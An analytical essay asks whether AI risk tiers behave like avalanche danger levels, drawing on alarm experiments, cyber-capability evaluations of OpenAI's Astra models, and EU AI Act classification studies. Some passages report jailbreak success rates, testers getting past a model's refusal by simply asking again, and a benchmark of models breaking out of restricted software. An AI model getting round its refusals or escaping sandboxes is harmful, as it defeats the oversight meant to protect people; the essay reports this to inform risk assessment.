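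The shares in the table imply a familiar distribution of faults in the three-stage system, with about 15 faulty containers given a yellow warning, 14 a red alarm and one a green light. Students repaired every container with a red alarm but fewer than a quarter of those with a yellow warning. Since they couldn't tell the correct warnings from the wrong ones, they would have let through 11 or 12 of the 15 faulty containers with a yellow warning. Nearly all the missed faults were therefore at the middle stage.

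The students had not misjudged the warning. A yellow warning was wrong 71% of the time, and both kinds of error cost the same, so ignoring it was the better bet. In general, it pays to act on a warning if

**p > c / (c + h)**

where p is the chance that the warning is right, c is the cost of acting needlessly and h is the cost of ignoring a warning that turns out to be right. If the two costs are equal, it pays to act above 50%. If a missed fault costs ten times as much as a needless repair, it pays to act above about 9%, and a student who ignored the yellow warnings would be making a serious mistake. Misses can thus pile up in the middle because people misjudge a warning or because they judge it correctly and accept the odds. Counting the misses can't tell the two apart.

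An earlier experiment by Wiczorek and Manzey, with the same simulated plant, had a similar result. As Wiczorek and colleagues summarise it, participants responded to about 70% of alarms from a yes/no system. With a three-stage system, they responded to 99% of alarms but only 31% of warnings. Their overall response rate fell to 47%, but the alerts they ignored were mostly the ones least likely to be right.

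People also simplify scales with many steps. *Do we really need more stages?* (Zirk, Wiczorek and Manzey, 2019) compared three- and four-stage alarm systems with two yes/no alarms, one with a stricter threshold and so fewer false alarms. Of the 14 participants with the four-stage system, ten ignored most of the lower warnings, and half responded to nearly all of the higher ones. Many had in effect turned four stages into two. Participants missed the fewest faults with the stricter yes/no alarm because they trusted it and acted on it, even though its stricter threshold meant it failed to signal more of them. Skiers who treat moderate and considerable alike, and stay at home at both high and extreme, simplify the avalanche scale in much the same way.

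Frequent false alarms make people less willing to respond. Manzey, Gérard and Wiczorek ran four experiments with 256 participants in total. In the first, the share of people who responded to nearly every alarm rose from 8% when half the alarms were correct to 90% when nine in ten were. In *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting*, Wickens and Colcombe (2007) found the same tendency among student pilots who watched for conflicts with other aircraft while doing a task that resembled flying. They found no benefit from using three alert levels instead of two, which is a reason not to expect too much from grading. They also concluded that a fairly high rate of false alerts was worth accepting because the consequences of missing a conflict were so serious.

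A danger rating of "considerable" (level 3) may come to feel like a false alarm when no avalanche happens, even though it isn't one. Most tours at this level end safely, even when the group makes poor decisions. Morgan and colleagues think this lack of feedback helps explain why people with more years of experience or more days in the mountains didn't understand the scale more accurately.

The comparison with alarms has limits. Almost a third of the containers were faulty, far more than the share of ski tours that end in an avalanche. Skiers can also look at the snow, choose a gentler slope or turn back, whereas these students had only the alert.

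### When the reader doesn't bear the risk

Skiers who read an avalanche rating of "considerable" are deciding whether to risk their own safety. With AI tiers, the developer usually reads the rating and decides what to do, while most of the people the model could harm have no part in the decision. Winkler and colleagues could reasonably argue that skiers may choose to accept more risk on some days than on others, but that argument doesn't extend to risks a company accepts on behalf of strangers.

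AI tiers do resemble danger levels in how much they leave open in the middle. The EU AI Act's rules for its top and bottom tiers leave little to decide, but for a high-risk system somebody has to judge how much remaining risk is acceptable. At OpenAI, somebody has to judge whether the safeguards for a High model are sufficient. (Critical isn't free of judgement either, since the company has to work out which safeguards would meet that standard.)

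Developers are unlikely to misread the labels, because they wrote the definitions and employ specialists to apply them. They may still place a model in the wrong tier. A more likely problem than misreading is that developers stand to lose different things than everyone else does.

Suppose that holding back a safe model costs its developer $1 million, and that releasing a dangerous one does $99 million of harm. By the rule for alarms, a model is worth holding back if the chance that it is dangerous exceeds 1%. If the developer would pay for only a tenth of the harm, holding the model back is in its own interest only if that chance exceeds about 9%. Both calculations favor releasing a model with a 0.1% chance of being dangerous and holding back one with a 30% chance. At 5%, the developer is better off releasing the model, even though the public would be better off if it were held back.

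A developer can understand a middle rating perfectly and still take more risk than the public would want. Lawsuits, regulation and damage to its reputation would all narrow that difference by making the developer bear more of the harm. The range in which interests conflict also needn't match the middle tier of any framework, since capability tiers don't state the probability of harm. But who bears the harm matters less when it is obvious whether to proceed, and that is least obvious somewhere between the extremes.

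Customers and officials also read AI ratings and, like the skiers, they didn't write the definitions. A company choosing a model, or an official deciding which systems to inspect, may see little more than the label. They are more likely to overestimate the risk than underestimate it, because "high" sounds like the top tier even where it is the middle one. If the Ipsos Reid result also applies to AI ratings, printing a careful definition beside the word would do little to correct that impression.

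That is an inference, because these surveys and experiments were about snow, aircraft and chemical containers. Morgan and colleagues gave a sorting test to people who don't read avalanche bulletins, and the same test would work equally well with the names of AI tiers.

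## Does use of AI systems fall as their risk tier rises?

In the Swiss GPS data, ski tourers covered about 400 times as much avalanche terrain at danger level 3 as at level 4, so hardly any of them had accidents at level 4. Harm from AI would follow this pattern only if people used top-tier models far less than middle-tier ones. Until September 2026, nobody could compare use of the two tiers at OpenAI, because its top tier, Critical, was empty. OpenAI has since put at least three models in that tier, all because of their cybersecurity capabilities.

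A count of the tasks people give each model would settle the question. Without that count, the best evidence is release dates, prices and access rules, and most of it doesn't fit the avalanche pattern.

### The release of a Critical model

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI reported in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that, after a few days of tests, it could not rule out that Astra, a model still in development, had reached the Critical threshold. The company paused internal work with Astra except where it met stricter security controls, such as isolated test environments, restricted network access and monitors that read the model's reasoning.

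On 1 September OpenAI rated Astra Critical in cybersecurity, the first model it had placed in that tier. It had already delayed parts of the model's development and release for several weeks, and it released the model as GPT-6 Astra two days after the rating. OpenAI calls Astra "the most capable model we have ever broadly deployed" in its *Safety overview* (2026).

The first outside users of GPT-6 Astra were a limited set of organisations in Daybreak, OpenAI's access programme for cyber defenders. According to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026), paying ChatGPT customers and outside developers were due to get the model within days. About a week after the launch, OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Astra* listed it as available in ChatGPT Work, in the coding tool Codex and through the company's developer interface. Enterprise customers had to switch it on themselves. At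 the end of September, OpenAI described "dots", always-on agents that run on Astra.

The Critical rating reduced exposure, but only for a while. OpenAI released the model 27 days after the first warning, and its own staff were already using it for some of that time. Swiss authorities similarly close a threatened road and reopen it once they have made it safe. OpenAI justified the release by arguing that its safeguards had made each use safe enough, an argument that did not depend on few people using the model. The release therefore counts against the middle-tier view.

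### What ordinary users can't do

OpenAI kept some of Astra's abilities from most customers, who can still use it for programming, browsing and office work. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) lists two kinds of cyber work that OpenAI blocks for users outside its trusted access programme: large-scale searches for software flaws by AI agents, and the development of exploits that chain several flaws together. Accounts that look risky get a version that refuses more requests.

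Vetted defenders can apply for a setting called Daybreak Blue, which first opened to a small group of testers. OpenAI measured how often its models completed security tasks with and without it. The comparison model is GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI rates High.

| Task | GPT-5.6 Sol, standard | GPT-5.6 Sol, Daybreak Blue | Astra, standard | Astra, Daybreak Blue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writing an exploit to prove that a flaw is real | 5% | 90% | 2.4% | 92% |
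| Simulating an attack to test defences | 8% | 66% | 7.4% | 76.9% |

For exploit writing, Daybreak Blue raises Astra's completion rate by a factor of 38. The amount of avalanche terrain ski tourers cover per day drops by a similar factor, 28, between level 3 and level 4, so access rules can in principle reduce exposure about as much as staying at home does. But OpenAI applies nearly the same restriction to its High model. For ordinary users, the exploit-writing rate falls only by half from GPT-5.6 Sol to Astra, and the rate for simulated attacks hardly falls. Exposure to the dangerous functions therefore depends mostly on who the user is and very little on the model's tier.

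These rates describe people who ask openly, but a determined attacker will try jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get round a model's refusals. On a fixed set of cyber jailbreaks, Astra refused 91.5% and the older GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59%. The comparison somewhat overstates Astra's advantage, because OpenAI chose prompts that were designed to beat earlier models. If each attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of getting past Astra, an attacker who tried ten times would have a 59% chance of succeeding at least once. In practice the attempts would not be independent, and the public version has further filters that this test left out.

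The best evidence here for the middle-tier view comes from two cheaper models, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, which OpenAI released on 22 September and rated High. OpenAI gave them the safeguards it had designed for their GPT-5.6 predecessors. GPT-6 Sol refused 79.8% of the same jailbreaks and GPT-6 Luna refused 87.5%, so an attack was more than twice as likely to work on GPT-6 Sol as on Astra. If developers guard their top tier better than the one below, as they should, some of the misuse will shift to the middle. Whether the harm shifts too depends on how much less capable High models are.

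### How far ability can jump between tiers

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) built Zero Energy, a simulated company network, to be harder to break into than its earlier test networks. AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) says that the network's security design had been reviewed and that it had no deliberately planted way in. GPT-6 Astra and its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, broke into the network in every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol never did, according to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026).

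Other tests show smaller gaps. OpenAI ran two of the tests in the table below, and the security firm Irregular ran the rest. The Zero Energy count comes from EconoTimes' *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026), and the FrontierCyber results by difficulty come from Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*.

| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol (High) | GPT-6 Astra (Critical) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero Energy: break into a company network | never | 11 of 11 completed runs | can't be calculated |
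| Sandbox Bench: break out of restricted software | 1 of 22 | 10 of 22 | 10 |
| FrontierCyber, easy: attack real products | 14% | 63% | 4.5 |
| FrontierCyber, medium | 15% | 30% | 2 |
| FrontierCyber, hard | 17% | 39% | 2.3 |
| FrontierCyber, elite | none | none | can't be calculated |
| CyScenarioBench: carry out a long attack | 27% | 59% | 2.2 |
| SRE-Bench: work out how a program functions | 68.7% | 99.2% | 1.4 |

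The ratios probably differ so much because some attacks need many steps in a row. Suppose an intrusion takes ten steps, all of which must succeed. A model that gets each step right 70% of the time will complete about 3% of intrusions, while one that gets each step right 99% of the time will complete about 90%. The second model is 1.4 times as good at a single step but 32 times as good at the whole attack. The increase from one AI tier to the next can therefore be much larger than on the avalanche scale, where risk per stretch of ski tour rose three- to fivefold with each increase in level from 1 to 3.

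The Zero Energy result is less precise than it looks. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs, so we can be 95% confident that its true success rate is above 78%. If GPT-5.6 Sol also had 12 attempts, its true rate could still be as high as 22%. Astra might then be only three or four times as likely to succeed as Sol.

AISI also switched off the models' cyber safeguards, so the result doesn't show what a member of the public could do. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) adds that no security team was watching the network and that a setup error gave GPT-6.2 Astra a head start. These are good reasons to doubt that it would beat a well-defended company every time. They matter less for comparing the models, provided that all three were tested under the same conditions. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre responded to the result by telling organisations to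 reassess their resilience now, as Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours*.

Astra's Critical rating depends on how well it does against the best defences, which is also in some doubt. OpenAI's experts gave Astra the source code of a widely used browser. After 29 hours it had a working attack on a version that lacked some of the usual protections, and it needed another 12 hours to adapt the attack to the official release. But Irregular saw no successful attacks on fully hardened targets.

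Even the smaller ratios support the view that harm is greatest in the top tier. On most of these tests, Astra succeeds at least twice as often as GPT-5.6 Sol, and each successful attack probably does more harm, since Astra can get into better-protected systems. Total harm would be lower at Critical than at High only if exposure fell by a factor greater than the product of these two increases. OpenAI's standard restrictions cut exploit writing by a factor of only about two between the tiers. Better resistance to jailbreaks could provide the rest of the reduction, but if somebody stole the model or found a reliable way round its safeguards, nothing would offset its greater ability.

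### Models don't come back down

AI models' risk ratings have so far only risen, whereas avalanche danger falls again after a storm. OpenAI deployed its first model rated High in cybersecurity in February 2026 and rated another Critical about seven months later.

OpenAI's cheaper models soon reached the top tier too. OpenAI launched GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol on 17 November and rates both Critical in cybersecurity, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026). Sol moved from the middle tier to the top in eight weeks. OpenAI calls Sol its "go-to model for everyday work" in *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*.

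The clearest evidence against applying the avalanche pattern to AI is that a model in a high risk tier can be the one a company's customers use every day, whereas Level 4 avalanche days are rare. Unless customers avoid GPT-6.2 Sol, a large share of OpenAI's use will soon be in the top cyber tier, if it isn't already.

In biology, by contrast, the top tier is still empty. OpenAI rated GPT-6 Astra High for biology because it scored below all four of the company's current indicators for Critical. Anthropic's ratings are similar. Its September 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5.5 treated the model as having reached the lower of two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. In November, Anthropic judged that Claude Mythos 5.2 had not crossed the higher threshold for biology, as the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*. Any biological harm from these models would therefore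 count towards the middle tier. That fits the middle-tier view, but only because no model has reached the top tier, and the case of cybersecurity suggests that one may do so soon.

The hazard can fall in some ways. A developer can withdraw a model it hosts, although this achieves little if the replacement is at least as capable. Software can also become harder to attack, and OpenAI reported the flaws Astra found to the software's maintainers. If defenders fixed enough flaws, a model with unchanged abilities could drop back below the Critical threshold. This would be the closest AI equivalent to a snowpack settling, but defenders would have to fix flaws faster than developers release stronger models.

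### Weights that nobody can recall

Access rules work only while the developer controls the model. When a company publishes a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, anyone with suitable computers can run a copy. The Decoder points out that monitoring, output filters and limits on users don't reliably carry over to such models. In one set of tests, the Chinese model DeepSeek V4-Pro sometimes refused to reverse-engineer software, but testers got past the refusal by asking again.

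The Chinese company Moonshot tried to reduce the hazard itself by removing material on cyberattacks from the training data of its model Kimi K3.1 Pro. This cut the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%, still far above its predecessor's 33%, according to The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026). Moonshot published the weights on 4 November. If somebody later finds a dangerous use for the model, Moonshot can't withdraw the copies or restrict them to vetted defenders, as OpenAI can with Astra. Users can also train the model further, and some may try to restore the skills Moonshot left out.

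Open models therefore bring a capability to everyone some time after the leading companies develop it. AISI found in 2025 that open models were 6 to 10 months behind in cyber skills, and The Decoder reports that the gap has since shrunk to about four months. An open model would match the Astra of September 2026 in January 2027 if the gap were four months, or in July 2027 if it were ten. These dates are rough, because AISI warns that the past gap doesn't predict whether open models will repeat the unusually large recent jumps.

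Open release supports the warning in the top-tier view that protection can lapse, because a developer's access rules have no effect on someone else's open model. The Swiss, by contrast, could keep maintaining their avalanche barriers.

### Cheaper models, more exposure

Falling prices also spread a capability, even when its developer never publishes the weights. In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (2026), the research group Epoch AI estimates that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls about 13-fold a year. If people keep spending the same amount on a capability, the number of tasks they can buy grows at the same rate:

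**tasks after t years = tasks now × 13ᵗ**

Use would grow 3.6-fold in six months, 13-fold in a year and 169-fold in two years. A 28-fold difference in exposure, the part of the avalanche gap that comes from people avoiding level 4, would disappear in about 16 months, and the full 400-fold gap in about two years and four months. So even if a top-tier model started as rarely used as level 4 terrain, low prices could bring the same ability into common use within a few years.

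People may not keep spending the same amount. If use grew only with the square root of the fall in cost, it would rise 3.6-fold in a year, and the 400-fold difference would last nearly five years. If cheaper models attracted many new kinds of customer, use would grow faster than 13-fold a year. Epoch AI's estimate is an average over benchmarks, so the cost of hacking may fall at a different rate.

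Recent prices have fallen faster than this trend. GPT-6 Astra cost $10 per million tokens (short pieces of text) of input and $50 per million tokens of output when it launched in September. Eleven weeks later, GPT-6.2 Sol cost $2 and $10, according to *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol AI models* (Rojas, 2026). The price of a model with a Critical cyber rating therefore fell fivefold, whereas a 13-fold yearly fall would have cut it by a factor of about 1.7 over the same period. But two models in the same tier may not be equally good, and a model that needs more tokens for a task can cost more to use than its price per token suggests.

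For attackers, lower cost mainly widens the choice of targets. Thesis9 puts the computing cost of GPT-6.2 Astra's quickest break-in at about $50. Suppose an attacker had a model that good without its safeguards, and each attempt on a real company had a 1% chance of success. An attack would pay only if a success was worth more than

**$50 / 0.01 = $5,000**

If costs fell 13-fold, the figure would be about $385. Many small businesses and private individuals would then be worth attacking, even though the model had not improved. Total harm could rise sharply while the harm per incident fell.

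This growth in use may eventually bring back a peak in the middle. Once a Critical cyber ability is cheap and common, OpenAI may well add a higher tier for rarer, more dangerous abilities. Critical would then be a heavily used middle tier, and harm previously counted in the top tier would be counted in the middle. The peak would return without any change in the existing models, as those who attribute the pattern to how harm is counted would expect.

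## Are AI systems most often misplaced at the middle tiers?

Anyone who counts use or harm by tier assumes that each system is in the right tier. A system placed too low goes without safeguards it needs, and one placed too high has safeguards that cost money but do little good. One reason to expect more of both mistakes in the middle is that a middle tier has a boundary on each side, while the top and bottom tiers have only one.

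### Two boundaries or one

Suppose a test measures a system's hazard with random errors that follow a bell curve. The standard error is the typical size of those errors. A middle-tier system one standard error from each boundary will score too high for its tier 16% of the time and too low another 16%, so the test will put it in the wrong tier about 32% of the time. A top-tier or bottom-tier system one standard error from its only boundary will be in the wrong tier 16% of the time.

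If systems are spread evenly along a three-tier scale, raters mistakenly place as many systems above each boundary as below it. Half of the misplaced systems then belong in the middle tier, and a quarter belong in each end tier. Half are also placed in the middle tier, even if raters don't tend to avoid the ends of the scale.

This arithmetic fails if the tiers differ much in width. A system at the centre of a middle tier six standard errors wide lands in the wrong tier only about 0.3% of the time. The arithmetic can also fail if systems cluster near one boundary. If 900 systems were one standard error below the lower boundary and 100 were in the middle tier, one standard error from each boundary, the test would misplace about 143 systems from the bottom tier and 32 from the middle. The middle tier would still have the higher error rate, but most of the misplaced systems would be from the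 bottom tier.

The table shows how often a system one standard error from its nearest boundary ends up in the wrong tier. A biased test changes these rates.

| Test | Bottom tier | Middle tier | Top tier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unbiased | 16% | 32% | 16% |
| Reads one standard error too low | 2% | 52% | 50% |
| Reads one standard error too high | 50% | 52% | 2% |

A biased test misplaces systems in one of the end tiers almost as often as in the middle. The direction of the bias also matters, because placing a system too high has different consequences from placing it too low.

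### The EU's test for high risk

A system can enter the EU AI Act's high-risk tier through product safety law or through the Act's list of sensitive uses. According to the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), the first route covers products and their safety components, but only where the law requires an outside body to assess the product. The second depends on the system's intended use.

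The provider, usually the company that builds the system, defines the intended use through its instructions, advertising and technical documents. If it presents a system as suitable for almost anything and doesn't consistently exclude high-risk uses, the system counts as high-risk. Excluding those uses in the terms of service isn't enough if the advertising promotes them.

Article 6(3) of the Act exempts some systems on the list because they pose no significant risk. A system may qualify if it does one of the following:

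- performs a narrow procedural task
- improves the result of work a person has already finished
- detects patterns in earlier human decisions, without replacing or influencing them unless a person reviews the result
- does preparatory work for an assessment

A system that profiles people can't use the exemption. Providers decide for themselves whether their systems qualify, under the supervision of national authorities. The law firm Faegre Drinker notes that providers must document their decision before they market a system, that they must also enter the system in an EU database, and that they risk penalties if they misclassify it.

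Providers have a financial reason to rate their systems' risk too low, and Gasiola and colleagues warn of "risk hacking", in which a company chooses whichever reading of risk suits it. A company can do this without lying. A one-in-a-million chance of harm in each interaction sounds negligible, but over a million interactions a year, the chance of at least one harmful interaction is 63%. A company that estimates probability only from past cases also has a reason to collect little data, because an unrecorded harm gets an estimated probability of zero.

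Rating a system too high can be expensive. The appliedAI Institute for Europe's *Risky Business or Safe Bets?*, a 2026 study of German AI startups, cites an estimate made for the Commission that a company with 50 employees would spend €216,000 to €319,000 on compliance for one product in the first year. Median funding for the startups in the study was €1.4 million to €2.4 million, depending on their risk level. An unnecessary high-risk rating could therefore cost a typical startup roughly a tenth to a fifth of all the money it had raised, although many startups are smaller than the company in the estimate.

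Nobody knows yet which mistake companies will make more often. The high-risk rules apply to listed uses from December 2027 and to regulated products from August 2028, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026. Until then, the evidence comes from people and models that classified systems as an exercise.

### Where people are unsure

Before the Act was final, appliedAI's *AI Act* (2023) assessed 106 AI systems used in company departments such as finance and marketing. It rated 19 high-risk (18%), 44 low-risk (42%) and one possibly prohibited. It was unclear whether the other 42 (40%) were high-risk or low-risk, so the share of high-risk systems could have been anywhere from 18% to 58%. The Commission had expected 5% to 15%.

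Nearly all of this uncertainty was at the lower boundary of the high-risk tier. The reviewers had trouble with terms such as "critical infrastructure" and "safety component". But they were sure that nine of the ten systems used in human resources were high-risk. A middle tier can be easy to apply when the law plainly names the use.

In the later startup study, only 69 of 628 companies (11%) were impossible to classify. The final law being clearer may explain some of the improvement, but the samples were very different, and the startup researchers often lacked information about the product. The line between high risk and lower risk was still hard to draw. For example, software that predicts when machines need maintenance may be low-risk in a factory but high-risk for wind turbines, because they are critical infrastructure. Shift-planning software may be low-risk if it relies on expected customer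 numbers and high-risk if it uses the characteristics of individual employees.

People who know their own product well also struggle with the law. In *Self-Service or Not?*, Schnitzer, Hoeving and Zillner (2026) gave 78 employees of a large industrial company an online questionnaire that led them through the Act's categories. Of the 67 who used the final version alone, 21 had difficulty with particular questions. Nine of them named the question about other EU product laws and outside assessment, whose answer determines whether a system is high-risk by the first route.

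The upper boundary also caused some confusion. In an earlier round with 11 employees, several answered the question about banned practices by imagining how somebody might misuse their system, although the question was about its intended use. Schnitzer and colleagues report that this often led to wrong classifications. They didn't measure how often people chose the right level, so their results show where people hesitate but not which tier has the most errors.

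The researchers also let a system be both high-risk and limited-risk, because a chatbot used in hiring, for instance, can have both sets of duties. The two-boundary arithmetic depends on each system having one place on a single scale, which isn't quite true under the Act.

### Where classifiers go wrong

Two other studies give error rates by level. For *AI Act Evaluation Benchmark*, Davvetas, Papademas and colleagues (2026) had a language model write 339 short descriptions of AI systems, each meant to fit one of four risk levels. They then gave the descriptions to a smaller model, which looked up relevant articles of the Act and chose a level for each.

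The startup researchers had five language models vote on each company's products, and two human reviewers then checked the results. Their comparison covers the 559 companies they could classify, each rated by its riskiest product.

The error rate for a level can mean either the share of systems belonging at that level that the classifier put elsewhere, or the share of systems the classifier put at that level that belonged elsewhere.

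| Level | Benchmark: belonged here, put elsewhere | Benchmark: put here, belonged elsewhere | Startups: belonged here, put elsewhere | Startups: put here, belonged elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | 11% | 14% | no cases | no cases |
| High | 12% | 18% | 0% | 28% |
| Limited (transparency duties) | 12% | 49% | 5% | 1% |
| Minimal or low | 71% | 3% | 19% | under 1% |

In both studies, systems that belonged in the bottom tier were the most likely to be misplaced, the opposite of what the two-boundary arithmetic predicts for an unbiased test. The benchmark model misplaced about 70 of the 99 minimal-risk descriptions, compared with roughly ten each at the high and limited levels. The startup models misplaced 51 of the 270 low-risk companies and none of the 142 high-risk ones.

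Most of the misplaced systems ended up in the middle tiers. The benchmark model made about 98 mistakes, and in about 88 of them it wrongly rated a system limited or high. The startup models made 58 mistakes, and in 55 of them they wrongly rated a company high-risk. The models usually rate a system correctly when it belongs in a middle tier, but many of the systems they place there belong elsewhere.

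Both classifiers therefore tended to overrate risk. In the benchmark, this may be partly because the instructions asked the model to consider privacy, misuse and civil liberties, which could make almost any system sound risky. The startup method had a different upward bias, because the companies had about four products each and the researchers kept only the highest rating. If the models had a 5% chance of wrongly rating any one product high-risk, a company with four harmless products would have had a 19% chance of getting a high-risk rating. In fact, 18% of low-risk companies got one.

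Davvetas and colleagues found the line between limited and minimal risk the hardest to draw, because the Act describes banned and high-risk systems explicitly but doesn't clearly define the two lower levels. At least 53 of the model's mistakes on the benchmark, more than half of the total, were minimal-risk descriptions that it rated limited. The boundary between these levels may not exist in law, and some legal scholars prefer to count them as one tier, which would eliminate those mistakes.

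Neither study is a good guide to how regulators will decide real cases. The benchmark's correct answers came from the instructions used to write the descriptions, and some are doubtful. For example, a system that manipulates social media to influence voters is labelled high-risk but could well be prohibited. Davvetas and colleagues present the test as a demonstration, and they used only one small model.

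The startup study's perfect score at the high-risk level is also less impressive than it looks. The reviewers started from the models' ratings, so they may have accepted some they wouldn't have chosen themselves. They didn't consider the Article 6(3) exemptions, so some companies they confirmed as high-risk may not be. The appliedAI Institute for Europe's *Risk Classification Database* notes that the 2023 review left the exemptions out too. And since no company had a prohibited product, high risk was the top tier of this sample, and only its boundary with the tier below mattered.

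### Ratings given as a precaution

AI developers sometimes choose the higher tier on purpose. In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with the stricter safeguards it calls AI Safety Level 3. *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) explains that the company could clearly rule out that every earlier model had reached the threshold for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. It could no longer do so for Claude Opus 4, though it hadn't established that the model had reached the threshold.

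OpenAI made a similar decision two months later. According to its *ChatGPT agent System Card* (2025), the company treated ChatGPT agent as High in biology and chemistry without definitive evidence that it could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. OpenAI reasoned the same way about its top tier in August 2026, when it couldn't rule out that Astra was Critical.

This policy in effect moves the boundary downwards. Suppose a developer uses the lower tier only if it is 95% sure that a model belongs there. A model that is truly one standard error below the boundary will get the higher rating 74% of the time, up from 16% if the developer simply went by the score. A model one standard error above the boundary will get the lower rating 0.4% of the time, down from 16%. With equal numbers of each, the precaution is worthwhile if rating a model too low is at least four times as bad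 as rating it too high. That condition seems easy to meet when the harm in question is thousands of deaths.

A later experiment suggests that the 2025 ratings may have been too high. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong et al., 2026) reports a randomised trial with 153 novices in a real laboratory. Help from AI models of that period made no significant difference to whether participants completed a core set of biology tasks. If a model can't help novices with basic laboratory work, it seems unlikely to help them much in making a weapon.

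But a trial of this size could easily miss a real effect. Suppose one in ten novices could complete the tasks unaided, and AI help doubled that to one in five. With about 76 people per group, the trial would fail to find a significant difference roughly 60% of the time. An average can also hide a large benefit to a few capable people, who are the ones a developer should worry about most. The results came out in February 2026, long after Anthropic and OpenAI had to decide.

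The models' true hazard in biology was probably below the threshold, which would mean the ratings were too high. The ratings were still reasonable, because neither company could show this at the time and rating the models too low could have been far worse. The downsides included the money spent on safeguards and any refusals that hindered legitimate biologists. The companies also got practice with stricter safeguards before they had models that clearly needed them.

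Precautionary ratings also affect the comparison of harm between tiers. They put models in the middle tier that belong just below it, and any harm those models do counts towards the middle tier's total. The tier can therefore appear more harmful even as its average model becomes less dangerous.

### A jump past the upper boundary

A rating that is too low would do the most harm at the upper boundary of the middle tier. Anthropic has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, a lower one for known weapons and a higher one for new ones. Zvi Mowshowitz agreed with Anthropic's November 2026 judgement that Claude Mythos 5.2 was below the higher threshold, but he doubted that the kind of tests Anthropic used would give advance warning of a sudden jump in ability.

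His doubt is about tests that leave out the ability that has changed. Running more of those tests reduces random error but doesn't fix the omission. A precautionary margin also helps little if a new model's abilities jump by more than the margin, which is plausible for tasks with many steps, such as breaking into a company network. The Hong trial can't settle the question, because it tested novices with older models and the higher threshold is about weapons that don't exist yet.

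Tests that miss a jump in capability give scores that are too low. In the table of biased tests, this puts half of the top-tier systems near the boundary in the middle tier, where they get middle-tier safeguards. If one of them caused a disaster, the deaths would count towards the middle tier, although the system belonged in the top tier.

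## Which tiers AI systems were in when incidents occurred

Testing the middle-tier view directly would mean looking up the system's tier at the time of every known AI incident and adding up the harm in each tier. Two projects have done part of this by labelling news reports of incidents with the EU AI Act's risk levels. Nobody seems to have done the same with developers' capability tiers, although some incident reports name the model involved.

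### News reports by EU risk level

The larger project, *RiskNet* (Zhang, Ye and colleagues, 2026), started with about 683 million records, nearly all of them news articles. It used keywords and then a language model to pick out reports of specific AI incidents. A report had to identify an actor, an AI system, the type of incident, and a time or place. That left 264,776 reports, which another program grouped into 54,386 incidents.

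To label the incidents by risk level, the researchers had a language model suggest labels for 2,285 of them. Two experts reviewed each suggestion, and a third settled disagreements. The researchers then trained several models on four-fifths of these incidents and tested them on the rest. The model they chose to label the whole dataset matched the experts' risk level only 54% of the time. It correctly identified whether an incident happened before or after a system's release 94% of the time, so the difficulty is mainly in assigning risk levels.

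Zhang and colleagues chart the share of incidents at each level, but the model mislabeled too many incidents for the chart to support a ranking. If the model's errors were spread evenly over the three wrong levels, a level with 5% of the incidents would appear to have 17%, and a level with 60% would appear to have 39%, making the levels look more alike than they are. The real errors are probably uneven, which could also put the levels in the wrong order.

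About two-thirds of the reports in the sample come from a commercial collection of negative Chinese news about AI, so the labels often apply European legal categories to systems outside Europe. The program also tends to split one incident into several. In a test with 351 known incidents, it found 476. If it split incidents at the same rate throughout, the true number of incidents in RiskNet would be closer to 40,000.

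The second project is smaller but has more usable figures. MIT's *AI Incident Tracker* uses a language model to label cases from the AI Incident Database, a public collection that relies on voluntary submissions. The tracker now puts 5% of incidents at the unacceptable level, compared with 3% in an earlier version, and 26% at high risk. MIT says the model agrees with expert consensus about as well as two experts agree with each other, but still advises readers to treat patterns in the data as indicative.

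If every incident has a level, about 69% are at limited or minimal risk. On the three-level reading of the Act, most incidents are therefore in the bottom tier, which contradicts the middle-tier view. On the four-level reading, limited risk is also a middle tier, so the share in the middle could be from 26% to 95%, depending on how the 69% splits between limited and minimal risk. It may well be near the top, because the most common purpose of the systems in MIT's data is making deepfake videos, and the Act's main duty for deepfakes is to disclose that they are artificial, which is typical of limited risk.

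### What those shares leave out

A level's share of incidents is weak evidence of its danger unless we know how many systems are at that level, and nobody does. The two German reviews give a very rough idea, putting the high-risk share at about 25% for startups and 18% to 58% for systems used in company departments. High-risk systems account for 26% of MIT's incidents, so their share of incidents could be anywhere from less than half to nearly one and a half times their share of systems. Neither review covers the same kinds of systems as the news does, and neither measures how much people use the systems.

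News coverage also favours some incidents over others. Daniel Atherton of the AI Incident Database told TIME that journalists cover only a subset of incidents, and that people don't submit all of those to the database. If journalists reported half of all wrongful arrests caused by facial recognition but only one in fifty harmful chatbot answers, the ratio of arrests to chatbot answers in the news would be 25 times the true ratio.

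Companies' own reports do little to fill the gap. *Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) combined three public databases and found 9,001 incidents since 2016, about a sixth as many as RiskNet. It could compare 1,901 of these with the financial filings of the companies involved, and the companies had reported fewer than 2% of them. The filings had warned of the relevant type of risk for 67% of system failures, but for only 2% of harms to society, such as damage to the news media or democracy.

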